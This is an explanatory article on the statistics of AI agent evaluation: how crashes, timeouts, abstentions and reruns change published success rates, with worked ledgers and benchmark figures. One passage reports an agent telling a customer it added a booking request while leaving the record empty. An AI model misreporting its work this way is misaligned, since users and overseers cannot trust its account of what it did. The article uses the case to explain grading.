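# Denominators and failed runs in the evaluation of AI agents

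## Runs, outcomes and the rates that can be made from them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions. It reads a request, calls a tool (such as a web browser, a terminal or a booking system), reads the result, and continues until it stops or is interrupted. Developers and buyers compare agents mainly by success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the task required.

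For AI agents, it isn't obvious what to count in either the numerator or the denominator of a success rate. A language model given an exam question almost always produces an answer that someone can mark. An agent's run may last an hour, and it can end because the agent finished, ran out of time, declined the task or was denied a permission, or because a server failed. Whoever computes the rate must decide whether to count each of these outcomes and, if so, how to score it. These decisions can change a published rate by more than the difference between competing models.

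### One run, from launch to verdict

A *task* is one problem with a fixed starting state and a rule for deciding success. A *run*, also called a "trial" or "attempt" in benchmark papers, is one launch of an agent on one task. A model's output varies from launch to launch, so Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several runs per task. A run's *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

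The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, runs it in a loop and records what happens. Anthropic divides it into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which launches the tasks, grades the results and adds them up. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its agent harness together. A *grader* scores a run and may be program code, another language model or a person.

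Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a run in six steps. ThinkingBox is a test environment for agents that work in business software. In the example, a traveller wants a quiet room noted on a hotel booking. At the start, the booking's special-requests field is empty and a support ticket is open. The agent succeeds if the booking includes the preference, the ticket shows the right resolution, and the reply makes clear that the room is subject to availability.

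The harness loads the task's records and selects the tools that the agent may use. It then opens an isolated session with fresh server processes, so that earlier runs cannot affect this one. A second language model plays the customer and gives out the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. When the conversation ends, the harness collects the final reply, the trajectory and the changes to the records. Test code compares the records with the expected ones, and a judge model answers one narrow question about the wording of the reply. The harness then shuts the session down, even if the run has failed.

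Graders judge a run mostly by the records because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. In Microsoft's example, the agent checks the reservation and tells the customer that it has added the request, but leaves the field empty. A grader that checked only the reply might pass that run.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, defines the verdict on a run as a product, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, in which each check is 1 or 0, so one failed check makes the whole run a failure. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday assistant tasks, grades runs the same way. One of its tasks requires the agent to choose a restaurant and name the files that support the choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed in 152; in 331 runs it failed only because it did not name its sources.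 The grading rule therefore changes the numerator, and the success rate is 98.3% if only the choice of restaurant counts and 28.6% if every check must pass.

A run can also end without yielding much evidence about the agent. The server processes may fail to start, the model provider may have an outage, or the judge model may never respond. These infrastructure errors are failures of the test setup rather than of the agent, and they can leave a run without a verdict. Other endings result from the agent's behavior or the rules it operates under. In a *timeout*, the run reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). In an *abstention*, the agent decides to stop without doing the task, by declining, reporting it impossible or asking a person. A *blocked action* is one the agent attempted but the environment prevented.

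There may be more *launched* runs (all runs started) than *scored* runs (those that received a pass or a fail). Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documents an adapter that connects the benchmark to other software. The adapter returns pass or fail, reports infrastructure failures separately and never converts them into benchmark failures.

### A ledger of 1,000 runs

The following ledger is invented. An evaluator launches 1,000 runs and sorts them by what became of each.

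| What became of the run | Runs | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and passed | 520 | |
| Finished and failed | 180 | |
| Timed out | 120 | 12 left a state that passes |
| Abstained | 50 | 30 of them on impossible tasks |
| Stopped by a permission block | 30 | |
| Crashed | 100 | never scored |
| **Launched** | **1,000** | |

At least four success rates come out of it, each of them arithmetically correct.

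| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs only | 520 / 700 | 74.3% |
| Crashes excluded | (520 + 12) / 900 | 59.1% |
| All launched runs | (520 + 12) / 1,000 | 53.2% |
| All launched runs, with credit for correct abstentions | (520 + 12 + 30) / 1,000 | 56.2% |

The rate drops from 74.3% to 59.1% because including the timeouts, abstentions and blocks adds 200 runs to the denominator but only 12 to the numerator. Counting the 100 crashes as failures lowers it by about another six points. That is also a choice, and if all 100 had passed, the rate over launched runs would be 63.2%. The last row assumes that an agent has done its job if it correctly reports that a task is impossible. A reader who sees only "success rate: 74.3%" cannot recover any of this. The remedy is *full-population reporting*, which accounts for every launched run by outcome and states the denominator of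 each rate.

The rate over finished runs can rise even when the agent completes no more tasks. Suppose a new version of the agent keeps working until the limit in 100 of the 180 runs that the old version finished but failed, and still succeeds in none of them. The rate over finished runs rises to 520/600, or 86.7%. The other three rates correctly stay the same, because the agent completes the same tasks as before.

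ShellBench contains a real case of similar size. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, passed 38.1% of its runs in the Claude Code harness. That is 9.2 points below its average over five harnesses, the largest such gap that Koc and colleagues found. The agent left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, but in no more than 0.4% of its runs in any other harness. Koc and colleagues identify these empty runs as the ones that failed every criterion, and they score them as failures. If an analyst dropped them instead, the pass rate would be 38.1/81.1, or 47.0%, which is within the model's range of 44.6% to 56.0% in the other four harnesses. Most of this apparent difference between harnesses therefore depends on whether empty runs count as failures.

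### What the agent can do, and what a user gets

The right rate depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher comparing two models usually wants to know what the agent can do when the setup works. A crashed test server doesn't show that, so the ledger's 59.1% is the natural starting point. Timeouts, abstentions and blocks stay in the denominator because they are part of the agent's behaviour under the stated limits and permissions.

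A company that plans to deploy the agent will want to know how often it succeeds for users. A crashed session fails the user whatever the cause, so the denominator has to be all launched runs. That makes 53.2% the better estimate, though arguably still an inexact one. The 100 crashes should count against the agent only to the extent that the product would crash in the same way, and a sandbox that crashed because the evaluator ran too many copies at once is poor evidence of that. Ideally, the evaluator would measure crashes on the system that users will actually have.

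If Muse Wonder Full's empty runs stem from a mismatch between model and harness, as their concentration suggests but does not prove, then 47.0% is the fairer estimate of the model's ability, though anyone who installs that pair should still expect 38.1%. Koc and colleagues report their safety results both ways. The average share of runs that fail a safety criterion ranges from 14.5% to 17.5% across harnesses when every run counts, and from 14.3% to 14.7% among runs that left files. The difference between harnesses is therefore real for a user, but the agents worked almost equally safely across harnesses when they produced something.

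Someone who already has a finished result can use the 74.3% figure to judge whether to trust it. The figure doesn't measure how often runs produce a finished result, so it fits neither purpose.

The reliability a user needs depends on who checks the agent's work. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of research on agent reliability, moderate reliability may be enough for augmentation, where a person reviews the output of, for example, a coding assistant. For automation, such as customer service without review, *Key Findings* treats a 90% success rate with an unpredictable 10% of failures as unacceptable.

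### Estimands, and the case of a timeout

A rate's *estimand* is the exact quantity it should estimate, including how interrupted runs count. Two teams may both publish a "success rate" but have different estimands, and extra runs will not remove the resulting difference between their figures.

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for clinical trials, where a patient may stop taking the drug or switch to a rescue medicine before the outcome is measured. The central text is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. It calls these interruptions *intercurrent events*. In the summary by ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, an estimand consists of the treatment, the target population, the variable, the summary measure and a description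 of how intercurrent events are handled. For an agent, the first four would be the model and harness with their limits, the set of tasks, the verdict and the average over runs.

ECRIN also stresses that the choice of estimand should guide data collection. This matters for agents too, because if a harness deletes the final state of every run that times out, nobody can find out later that 12 of the 120 had reached a passing state.

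The guideline distinguishes five strategies for intercurrent events, and *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* lists the values each one uses. Each strategy has some counterpart for handling timeouts. The figures below exclude the crashes and start from the ledger's 900 remaining runs.

Under a *treatment policy* strategy, the analyst uses the actual value of the outcome, whether or not the event occurred. For a timeout, this means grading whatever state the agent left at the limit, which gives a rate of 532/900, or 59.1%. Li and colleagues apply the same rule to the step limit in ThinkingBox, assigning the verdict when the agent terminates or the run reaches its maximum length. A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so a run succeeds only if it finishes within the limit and passes. All 120 timeouts then fail, and the rate is 520/900,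 or 57.8%. This can be justified because an agent that changed the booking but was still working when time ran out may have told the customer nothing.

The *hypothetical* strategy uses the value that would have arisen without the event, e.g., the verdict if the agent had had unlimited time. The resulting rate can't be determined from the ledger alone. It could lie anywhere between 57.8%, if more time would have spoiled even the 12 passing states, and 640/900, or 71.1%, if every timed-out run would have passed. Unlike a physician, who cannot treat the same patient again from the same starting point, an evaluator can reset the task and launch new runs with a higher time limit, though this requires extra computing.

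The *while on treatment* strategy uses values up to the event. An agent does nothing after the limit, so with a grader that inspects the final state, this strategy gives the same 59.1% as treatment policy. The results would differ only if the grader also credited a good state that the agent reached earlier and then undid.

A *principal stratum* strategy restricts the population to patients who would not experience the event, or, for agents, to tasks on which the agent would not time out. The rate over finished runs looks like a crude version of this, but which runs finish depends on the agent, so two agents scored this way may be judged on quite different tasks. Benchmark designers can also restrict the population before any model has run. Li and colleagues removed tasks on which the interaction repeatedly failed to terminate. This is a sensible way to clean a benchmark, but it also removes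 some of the situations in which agents get stuck.

Statisticians do not regard all of the guideline's strategies as equally sound. Fleming (2025) regrets that the guideline has led many clinical trials to propose while-on-treatment, hypothetical or principal-stratum strategies for their primary endpoints, because these strategies use information from after randomisation. The same objection applies to the rate over finished runs, because whether a run finishes is determined after launch and depends on the agent under test.

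Unscored crashes need to be treated separately from timeouts. According to the study notes *Estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials E9(R1)*, one purpose of the guideline is to distinguish missing data from intercurrent events. An analyst can decide how to count the final state of a timed-out run, but when a run crashes without a score, the analyst can only exclude it, assume a value or run it again.

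### One success, or success every time

All the rates so far count individual runs. When evaluators launch several runs per task, they can also count by task. Two common measures are *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs on a task passes, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k pass. The plain rate per run is pass@1.

If an agent passes a given task with probability p, independently each time, its chance of passing at least once in k runs is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of passing all k is pass^k = p^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of the time, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three runs out of three. Its chance of passing at least once is 98%. In practice p is unknown. If c of n recorded runs on a task are passes, the standard estimates are 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k, where C(a, b)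 is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with 15 passes in 20 runs has an estimated pass@3 of 99.1% and pass^3 of 39.9%.

ShellBench has three runs for every combination of task, model, harness and reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, passed 62.5% of single runs. It passed at least one of the three runs in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%.

If every task were equally hard for Astra, with p = 0.625, pass@3 would be 94.7% and pass^3 only 24.4%. The observed values are much closer together, so the tasks differ in difficulty, and Astra passes some nearly always and others almost never. The full distribution can be calculated from the three published rates. Astra passed three times in 48.8% of cases, twice in about 14.8%, once in about 11.5% and never in 24.9%. Retrying can help only in the middle two groups, roughly a quarter of the cases. Some of that inconsistency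 may come from the grader, because Koc and colleagues found that the automated judge gave both a pass and a fail to six of 40 unchanged submissions when it graded them repeatedly.

Cost can also be measured per run or per success. An average Astra run in ShellBench used an estimated $1.10 of tokens at list prices. The cost per success includes the failed runs, so it is $1.10 divided by the pass rate of 0.625, or $1.76. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model with a pass rate of 61.4% at $0.19 per run, the cost per success is $0.31. Both figures exclude the cost of grading. They are also averages over all tasks and do not give the cost of completing a particular task, because repeated runs on a task that the agent never passes add cost but no successes.

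Leaving out interrupted runs also makes an agent look cheaper. If each run in the ledger cost $1, the cost per success would be $1.35 (700/520) counting only finished runs and $1.88 (1,000/532) counting all launched runs.

Three runs give a coarse view of consistency. ThinkingBox-Bench runs each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of runs and passed all 20 on 47.53% of tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, passed 57.37% of runs and all 20 on 17.60% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, would look like one of the best agents available to a buyer who saw only that it passed at least once on 89.35% of tasks. It passed 51.70% of runs and all 20 on 10.93% of tasks.

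Models with similar single-run pass rates can differ widely in consistency. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of single runs and Opus 5 passed 66.50%, a difference that Li and colleagues consider compatible with sampling error. But Microsoft reports that GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 of the 507 tasks, or 25.25%, and never passed 45 of them. The two models' rates of passing all 20 runs differ by 22 percentage points.

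Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect a good result every time. Pass@k needs more caution for business tasks, because ThinkingBox restores the original records before each run and a real business can't. If an agent cancels the wrong hotel booking, it cannot begin a second attempt from a clean state, and the customer may not know that one is needed. Li and colleagues note that many failed runs made valid changes to the records and ended with no outward sign of failure. For such work, pass@20 measures what the model can achieve when the records are reset between runs, and only the single-run and pass^k rates come close to what a user gets.

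The unit of counting also affects the margin of error. Treating Opus 5's 10,140 runs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.47 percentage points. Li and colleagues report 1.91, which they compute across tasks because 20 runs on one task largely repeat the same measurement. More runs per task improve the estimate of consistency, but making the overall rate much more precise requires more tasks.

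The way an evaluator counts crashes matters more when runs are repeated. An agent that never makes a mistake may still run on a system where one run in ten crashes at random, as in the ledger. If crashes count as failures, its single-run rate is 90%, its pass@20 is practically 100%, and its pass^20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Even with a crash rate of 1%, its pass^20 would be only 82%. An all-k figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of crashes and the rule for replacing them. ShellBench reports 53,100 graded runs, exactly the number its design requires (59 pairs of model and harness, 100 tasks, three effort levels, three runs), but the total would be the same whether no runs had crashed or the evaluators had replaced every crashed run.

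## Runs that crash or are never scored

Infrastructure errors, such as a provider outage, can stop a run at any stage. The sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works, may fail to build or crash during the task. The model provider may reject requests because the evaluator has sent too many in a short time (a rate limit). An expired login can stop the agent before its first step. A run can finish normally and still get no score because the grading code has a bug or a judge model returns text in which the harness can't find a verdict.

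How often this happens depends heavily on the setup. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that infrastructure errors affected between 0.5% and 5.8% of runs when only the memory and processing power available to each run varied. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which also used Terminal-Bench, reports that such errors affected roughly 27% of the trials in one of its analyses.

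An evaluator can treat such a run in four ways:

- count it as a failure, so that it stays in the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator;
- exclude it from both;
- launch the task again and use the new result;
- report it separately, as an outcome of its own beside passes and failures.

Separate reporting doesn't yield a success rate by itself, but it can accompany any of the other treatments.

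### Whether a crash counts against the agent

The best case for excluding some runs is that they never tested the agent. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in software that changes while they work. One experiment moves a clinic session to a new location after the agent has seen the old one, to test whether the agent notices before it books. If the move happens too early, the agent never sees the old location, so a wrong booking isn't evidence about how it handles stale information. EnvOS therefore checks first whether a run was valid, and only then whether the agent succeeded.

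Two features of this procedure help prevent runs from being excluded just because they failed. Kadu and colleagues fix the rules for validity before any run, so nobody can respond to a disappointing result by searching for a fault in the setup. They also count a valid run as a failure if it uses up the permitted number of actions.

Users want finished tasks, which is one reason to count crashes. Another is that the agent's own actions cause some of them, and if the evaluator drops those runs, an agent scores higher by crashing on tasks that it would otherwise have failed. *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes evaluations in which an error is itself a meaningful outcome, such as when an agent crashes after doing part of the work.

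Often a crash isn't clearly the fault of either the agent or the infrastructure. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Anthropic found that some models begin by installing many standard data-science packages. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the sandbox runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The agent's choice of method therefore caused the crash, even though it looks like an infrastructure error in the log.

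A short spike in memory use can also kill a sandbox, even when the agent's method would otherwise have fitted in memory. Anthropic's remedy is to specify two figures for each task: the memory guaranteed to a run, and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The evaluator should choose them so that scores at the two figures differ only by noise. A run that exceeds the higher limit can then reasonably count as the agent's failure. Buchanan and colleagues use a similar safeguard when they repair tasks, giving the known correct solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needs. If even that solution can't run within the limits, the task is defective and needs separate treatment.

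A crash can also result from the combination of harness and sandbox. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, adapted the Terminal-Bench sandboxes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. One change installed a small system package whose absence had crashed the agent. Buchanan and colleagues recount Z.ai's report that the sandbox changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The model was not responsible for the missing package, and an agent in a different harness might not have needed it. But someone who runs Claude Code on a machine without the package would still encounter the crash.

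Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's standard scorers mark an agent's answer incorrect if it doesn't follow the requested format, but a run remains unscored if the judge model's verdict is unreadable, because the scoring itself failed.

### The bias from leaving runs out

The effect of exclusion depends on how many runs are missing and on how they would have ended. Let *u* be the share of launched runs without a score, *s* the pass rate of the scored runs, and *m* the pass rate that the unscored runs would have had if nothing had gone wrong. The rate without crashes would be (1 − u)s + um. Exclusion gives s, so its bias is

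s − [(1 − u)s + um] = u(s − m).

Excluding unscored runs biases the pass rate by the share of runs that are unscored times the difference between the pass rate of the scored runs and the pass rate the unscored runs would have had. If crashes are random, the two pass rates are equal on average and excluding the unscored runs introduces no bias on average. Excluding them overstates the agent's pass rate if crashes mostly happen in runs that would have failed anyway.

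In the ledger of 1,000 runs, 100 crashed, so u is 10%, and s is 532/900, or 59.1%. The value of m is unknown, so the table shows the error each treatment would produce under different assumptions.

| Share of the 100 crashed runs that would have passed | Rate without crashes | Error if excluded | Error if counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.2% | +5.9 points | 0 |
| 20% | 55.2% | +3.9 points | −2.0 points |
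| 40% | 57.2% | +1.9 points | −4.0 points |
| 59.1% | 59.1% | 0 | −5.9 points |
| 100% | 63.2% | −4.1 points | −10.0 points |

Counting crashed runs as failures understates the pass rate by u × m, where u is the share of runs that crashed and m is the share of those that would have passed. This is more accurate than excluding crashed runs when m is less than half of s, the pass rate among scored runs. For the ledger, that means fewer than about 30 of the 100 crashed runs would have passed.

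The top and bottom rows show that the pass rate would have been between 53.2% and 63.2% if the 100 unscored runs had not crashed. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of unscored runs. The bounds hold regardless of why the runs crashed, but they don't include sampling error, which more runs would reduce. A second agent that passed 60% of its 1,000 runs with no crashes could be better or worse than the ledger's agent, and only information about the missing runs can show which.

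Logs may help estimate m. If a provider outage stopped the run before the agent's first action, the crash was probably unrelated to the agent's chance of passing, and m should be close to the usual pass rate on those tasks. If the sandbox crashed after an hour of growing memory use, the agent may have contributed to the crash, and m could differ from that rate. The evaluator can also fix the fault, rerun the crashed tasks and see how many pass.

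### Measurements of infrastructure noise

Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides some evidence about m. Anthropic ran it because its scores did not match the public leaderboard and up to 6% of its tasks were failing from sandbox errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Its system killed any sandbox as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, whereas the leaderboard's provider let sandboxes exceed them temporarily.

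The company then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. When it strictly enforced the recommended resources, the error rate was 5.8%. With three times the resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change by more than noise. Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution. So m was well below s here, and excluding the crashes would have inflated the score. For example, if 60% of the scored runs had passed and 20% of the crashed ones would have, the bias would be 5.8% × 40 points, or 2.3 points.

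Between three times the resources and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost four. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Much of the rest probably came from methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

Between the two extreme settings, errors fell by 5.3 points and success rose by six. Someone who saw only those settings could easily and wrongly conclude that nearly every rescued run had passed. Anthropic attributes the rise primarily to the falling error rate, but its figures for the intermediate settings only partly support this.

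The effect is smaller for tasks that need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, ten times each, and found that five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this formally. It recommends running evaluations on several days and being sceptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless the setups are documented and matched.

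### Why rerunning does not always help

Rerunning crashed tasks leaves every task with a score, but whether this solves the problem depends on what caused the crash.

Suppose that half of an agent's runs are short, and that these pass 80% of the time and never crash. The other half are long and would pass 40% of the time, but half of these long runs crash, regardless of how well they are going. Without crashes, the agent would pass 60% of its runs.

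Of 1,000 launched runs, 500 are short, and 400 of those pass. Of the 500 long runs, 250 crash, and 100 of the other 250 pass. The pass rate is 50% (500/1,000) if the evaluator counts crashes as failures and 66.7% (500/750) if the evaluator excludes them.

The evaluator now reruns the 250 crashed runs. If the agent is as likely as before to take a short route, half of the new runs are short. These never crash, and 80% of them pass. Half of the long ones crash. The new scored runs therefore have the same 66.7% pass rate as the old ones, and the rate stays at 66.7% if the evaluator keeps rerunning crashes until every run has a score. The reruns restore the full denominator, but they replace long runs with short ones, so the result is as biased as if the crashed runs had been excluded.

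The result is different if length is a property of the task. A long task is still long when the evaluator reruns it, so rerunning until every task has a score gives half short tasks at 80% and half long tasks at 40%, which averages to the correct 60%. Excluding the crashed runs would still give 66.7%. Rerunning corrects for some tasks crashing more often than others, but not for crashes that depend on what the agent does within a task. If an agent sometimes chooses a method that needs a lot of memory and sometimes one that needs little, a rerun gives it another chance to choose the one that needs little.

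The Inspect documentation similarly warns that if a bug in the agent appears only with certain inputs, retries give those inputs additional attempts and perhaps a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises evaluators who use retries to check afterwards whether the results of the retried runs differ significantly from the rest. A simple precaution is to publish two rates, one from first launches alone and one after reruns, along with the number of reruns.

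### One missing run out of three

A missing run is particularly awkward when the evaluator wants to count the tasks on which the agent succeeds every time. Suppose two of a task's three runs pass and the third crashes. If the evaluator counts the crash as a failure, the task doesn't qualify. If the evaluator counts only scored runs, the task qualifies, but it had to pass only two runs instead of three, which is easier. The evaluator can also drop the task or repeat the missing run.

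Suppose an agent runs each task three times, 10% of runs crash at random, and each run that doesn't crash passes with probability 0.9. Without crashes, the agent would pass all three runs on 0.9³, or 72.9%, of tasks. With them, 27.1% of tasks lose at least one run. Counting crashed runs as failures lowers the all-three score to 53.1%, while requiring only that all the scored runs pass raises it to 75.3%. Dropping the incomplete tasks gives the right answer on average, but only because the crashes are random and all tasks are equally hard. If runs on difficult tasks crash more often, the tasks that remain are mainly easy ones.

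Evaluation software can make unscored runs hard to see. By default, Inspect averages the runs on each task before it computes the overall rate. UK AISI explains that a task with one correct run and one unscored run averages to 1.0, and the summary counts one scored task and no unscored ones. The unscored run appears only in the individual records.

### How published evaluations have treated errors

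In the Terminal-Bench analysis with the 27% figure, Buchanan and colleagues studied how agents fail. They kept only trials that ended in a pass, a completed but wrong answer, or an agent timeout, and filtered out all other errors. The filter makes sense because they wanted to know whether agents gave wrong answers or ran out of time, and a crashed sandbox shows neither. The 27% figure describes the trials behind their analysis. It isn't an error rate for the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and it doesn't show how the leaderboard scores errors.

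Applying the same filter to a success rate would leave very wide bounds. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining 73% of trials, its success rate if no trials had hit errors could be anything from 43.8% to 70.8%. The overall figure of 27% also doesn't show whether the filter affected all agents equally, which would matter for a ranking.

In an older case, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure challenges, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The missing 23 problems are 4.6% of the benchmark. A score of 70% on 477 problems would correspond to 66.8% on all 500 if the model failed every missing problem, and 71.4% if it solved them all. This hardly matters when comparing the two models if both attempted the same problems, but it does matter when comparing either with another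 company's score on the full set.

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo and test the company's assistant, Fo, with and without its guardrails, against three base models and an open-source assistant, OpenClaw. The assistants run errands such as ordering a present or arranging a repair in a simulated world. Each of the six configurations made 882 runs, three on each of 294 tasks.

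When the test setup decided the outcome of a run, Olieslagers and colleagues reran the task on a clean account and replaced the old result with the new one. They also did 53 reruns of one base model, GLM 5.3 Flash, because several computing hosts can serve it and they wanted a single host to handle every request. They chose between repeated attempts based on which host served them, not whether they passed, so they could not use the rule to pick successes. Dropping every run in which another host handled a request would not have changed any of the main comparisons.

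They do not rerun a task when its graders disagree. On email tasks, two judge models from different families grade each criterion, and if they disagree, the run normally remains unmeasured. Between 8 and 26 of the 882 runs in each configuration remained unmeasured, mostly for this reason.

The simulated user, a language model that answers the assistant's questions, also causes errors. An audit of all 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. Olieslagers and colleagues exclude a run for such a mistake only if it could have changed a criterion that the run failed, so the rule can remove failures but never successes. It removed 32 runs across the six configurations. Keeping all 32 would change each configuration's completion and trust rates by at most 0.8 points, and excluding every run with any such mistake would change them by at most two points. Neither change would alter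 the configurations' ranks.

The published counts are enough to bound the effect of missing runs. On 60 tasks that tempt the assistant to do something the user hasn't agreed to, each configuration should have 180 runs. Fo has 172 measured runs and avoided a violation in 162 of them, or 94.2%. Its rate over all 180 runs would be 90.0% if all eight missing runs were violations and 94.4% if none were. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the base models, the same calculation gives 72.8% to 76.1%. Missing runs therefore can't explain Fo's lead on these tasks. The assistant's maker wrote the tasks, however, and they may not represent what users ask for.

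Even these accounts have gaps. The table of reruns has no separate column for runs replaced after the test setup failed, so a reader can't judge how much rerun bias was possible. The study also lists 313 measured runs for Opus 5.5, although its stated design of 104 completion tasks with three runs each should give 312. The discrepancy is far too small to affect the findings, but a reader would need a list of every launched run to trace it.

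Olieslagers and colleagues report the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded, counting only tasks that the system ran three times. Fo scores 62% and Opus 5.5 scores 57%. Because the systems can be missing runs on different tasks, the two scores may not cover exactly the same tasks.

### What evaluation software does by default

Many evaluators don't choose how to treat failed runs, because their software has a default. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, and UK AISI's documentation describes no automatic retries unless the evaluator asks for them. If the evaluator sets Inspect to tolerate errors in, for example, up to 10% of runs, it continues, prints a warning and leaves the failed runs out of the success rate.

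In an example from *Scoring Policy*, one of four runs is correct, one is incorrect, one has a scoring error, and one has an unreadable verdict from the judge model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the two scored runs. Over all four runs, the success rate is 25% if both unscored runs are counted as failures and 75% if both are counted as successes. The evaluator can also tell Inspect to score the state the agent had reached when an error interrupted it. Those runs then count in the denominator, provided the scorer can handle an unfinished state.

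By contrast, Harbor, the framework that hosts Terminal-Bench 2.1, counts a missing score as zero in its default average, according to Harbor's *Metrics*. Dataset authors can supply their own calculation. Harbor's *Configs* sets retries to zero by default. If the evaluator allows retries, a default list still rules them out for certain errors, including agent timeouts and safety refusals, but also missing score files, unreadable grader output, failed logins and exhausted usage limits at the model provider. An evaluator's expired password could therefore lower an agent's score under the default average.

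| Default | Inspect | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error | None | None |
| Run without a score | Left out of the average, if the evaluator lets the evaluation continue | Counts as 0 |
| Rate for the ledger | 59.1% (with 10% errors tolerated) | 53.2% |

The scores for the same 1,000 runs would therefore differ by almost six points between two widely used frameworks, even if nobody made a mistake. This assumes that both frameworks grade the timed-out runs on their final state, as in the ledger.

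Retries can also remove the evidence that an error happened. Inspect keeps the original errors in the record of a retried run. A guide from LangChain, which makes software for building and testing agents, describes how to skip logging runs with errors, find the tasks without a successful run, and add new runs to the same experiment. This is convenient after a brief network failure, but the finished experiment shows no sign of the errors, so the evaluator has to count them separately.

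### Intention-to-treat and its limits

When patients in a clinical trial stop taking a drug because it makes them ill or doesn't seem to work, analyzing only those who completed the course would make the drug look better than it is. Statisticians usually prevent this with *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares the groups while keeping every patient in the one they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. Counting all launched runs follows the same principle, since each run stays in the denominator whatever happens after launch.

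The comparison with clinical trials supports keeping crashed runs in the denominator, but it doesn't show that they should count as failures. A doctor can still measure the blood pressure of a patient who stops taking a blood-pressure drug, whereas a crashed run may have no outcome to measure. When patients leave a trial without a final measurement, statisticians have to make an assumption about the missing values, and counting them all as failures is only one option.

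The rule also serves a different purpose in clinical trials, where random assignment makes two groups of patients comparable and dropping patients later can undo this. Agents on a benchmark are comparable because they attempt the same tasks from the same starting states. If crashes remove different tasks for different agents, the evaluator can rerun the missing tasks, subject to the rerun bias, or compare the agents only on tasks where both have scores.

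Patients also stop taking drugs outside trials, so a doctor can use an intention-to-treat result to predict roughly what will happen when prescribing the drug. But an evaluator's sandbox may crash for reasons that no user will ever encounter. Suppose two agents would pass 60% and 50% of their runs, and a shared sandbox crashes at random in 10% of them. If crashes count as failures, the agents score 54% and 45%, so the better agent still leads. If instead the sandbox works but the better agent's model provider has an outage during 20% of its runs, that agent scores 48% and falls behind the other's 50%. That ranking is right for users only if the provider's outages affect them as often as they affected the evaluator.

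## Runs that hit a time, token or step limit

Almost every harness limits how long a run may last, because a stuck agent could otherwise spend money indefinitely. The limit may apply to time, tokens, steps (also called turns) or cost. A time limit penalises agents whose model provider responds slowly, a token limit penalises long reasoning, and a step limit favours agents that do a lot in each step. Unlike most crashes, a timeout depends on a number the evaluator chose, so a different number would have stopped different runs.

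### Three readings of a timeout

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program when a 15-minute limit stops it. If the evaluator counts the timeout as a failure, the success rate measures how often the agent finishes the job correctly within 15 minutes. A company whose customers are waiting for the repair needs to know this rate, because a repair that takes an hour is of little use to it.

The evaluator can also treat the run as *censored*, a statistical term for a run cut off before anyone saw its outcome. The evaluator knows only that the agent hadn't finished after 15 minutes. This approach is suitable for evaluating what the agent could do with more time. That matters when testing whether a model can break into a computer network, because an attacker can leave the model running overnight, and counting the timeout as a failure would understate the danger.

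Finally, the evaluator can grade the program as the agent left it when time ran out. The program may already pass every test while the agent is still double-checking. This grade measures how good the work is at that point, which matters if a person will then take it over.

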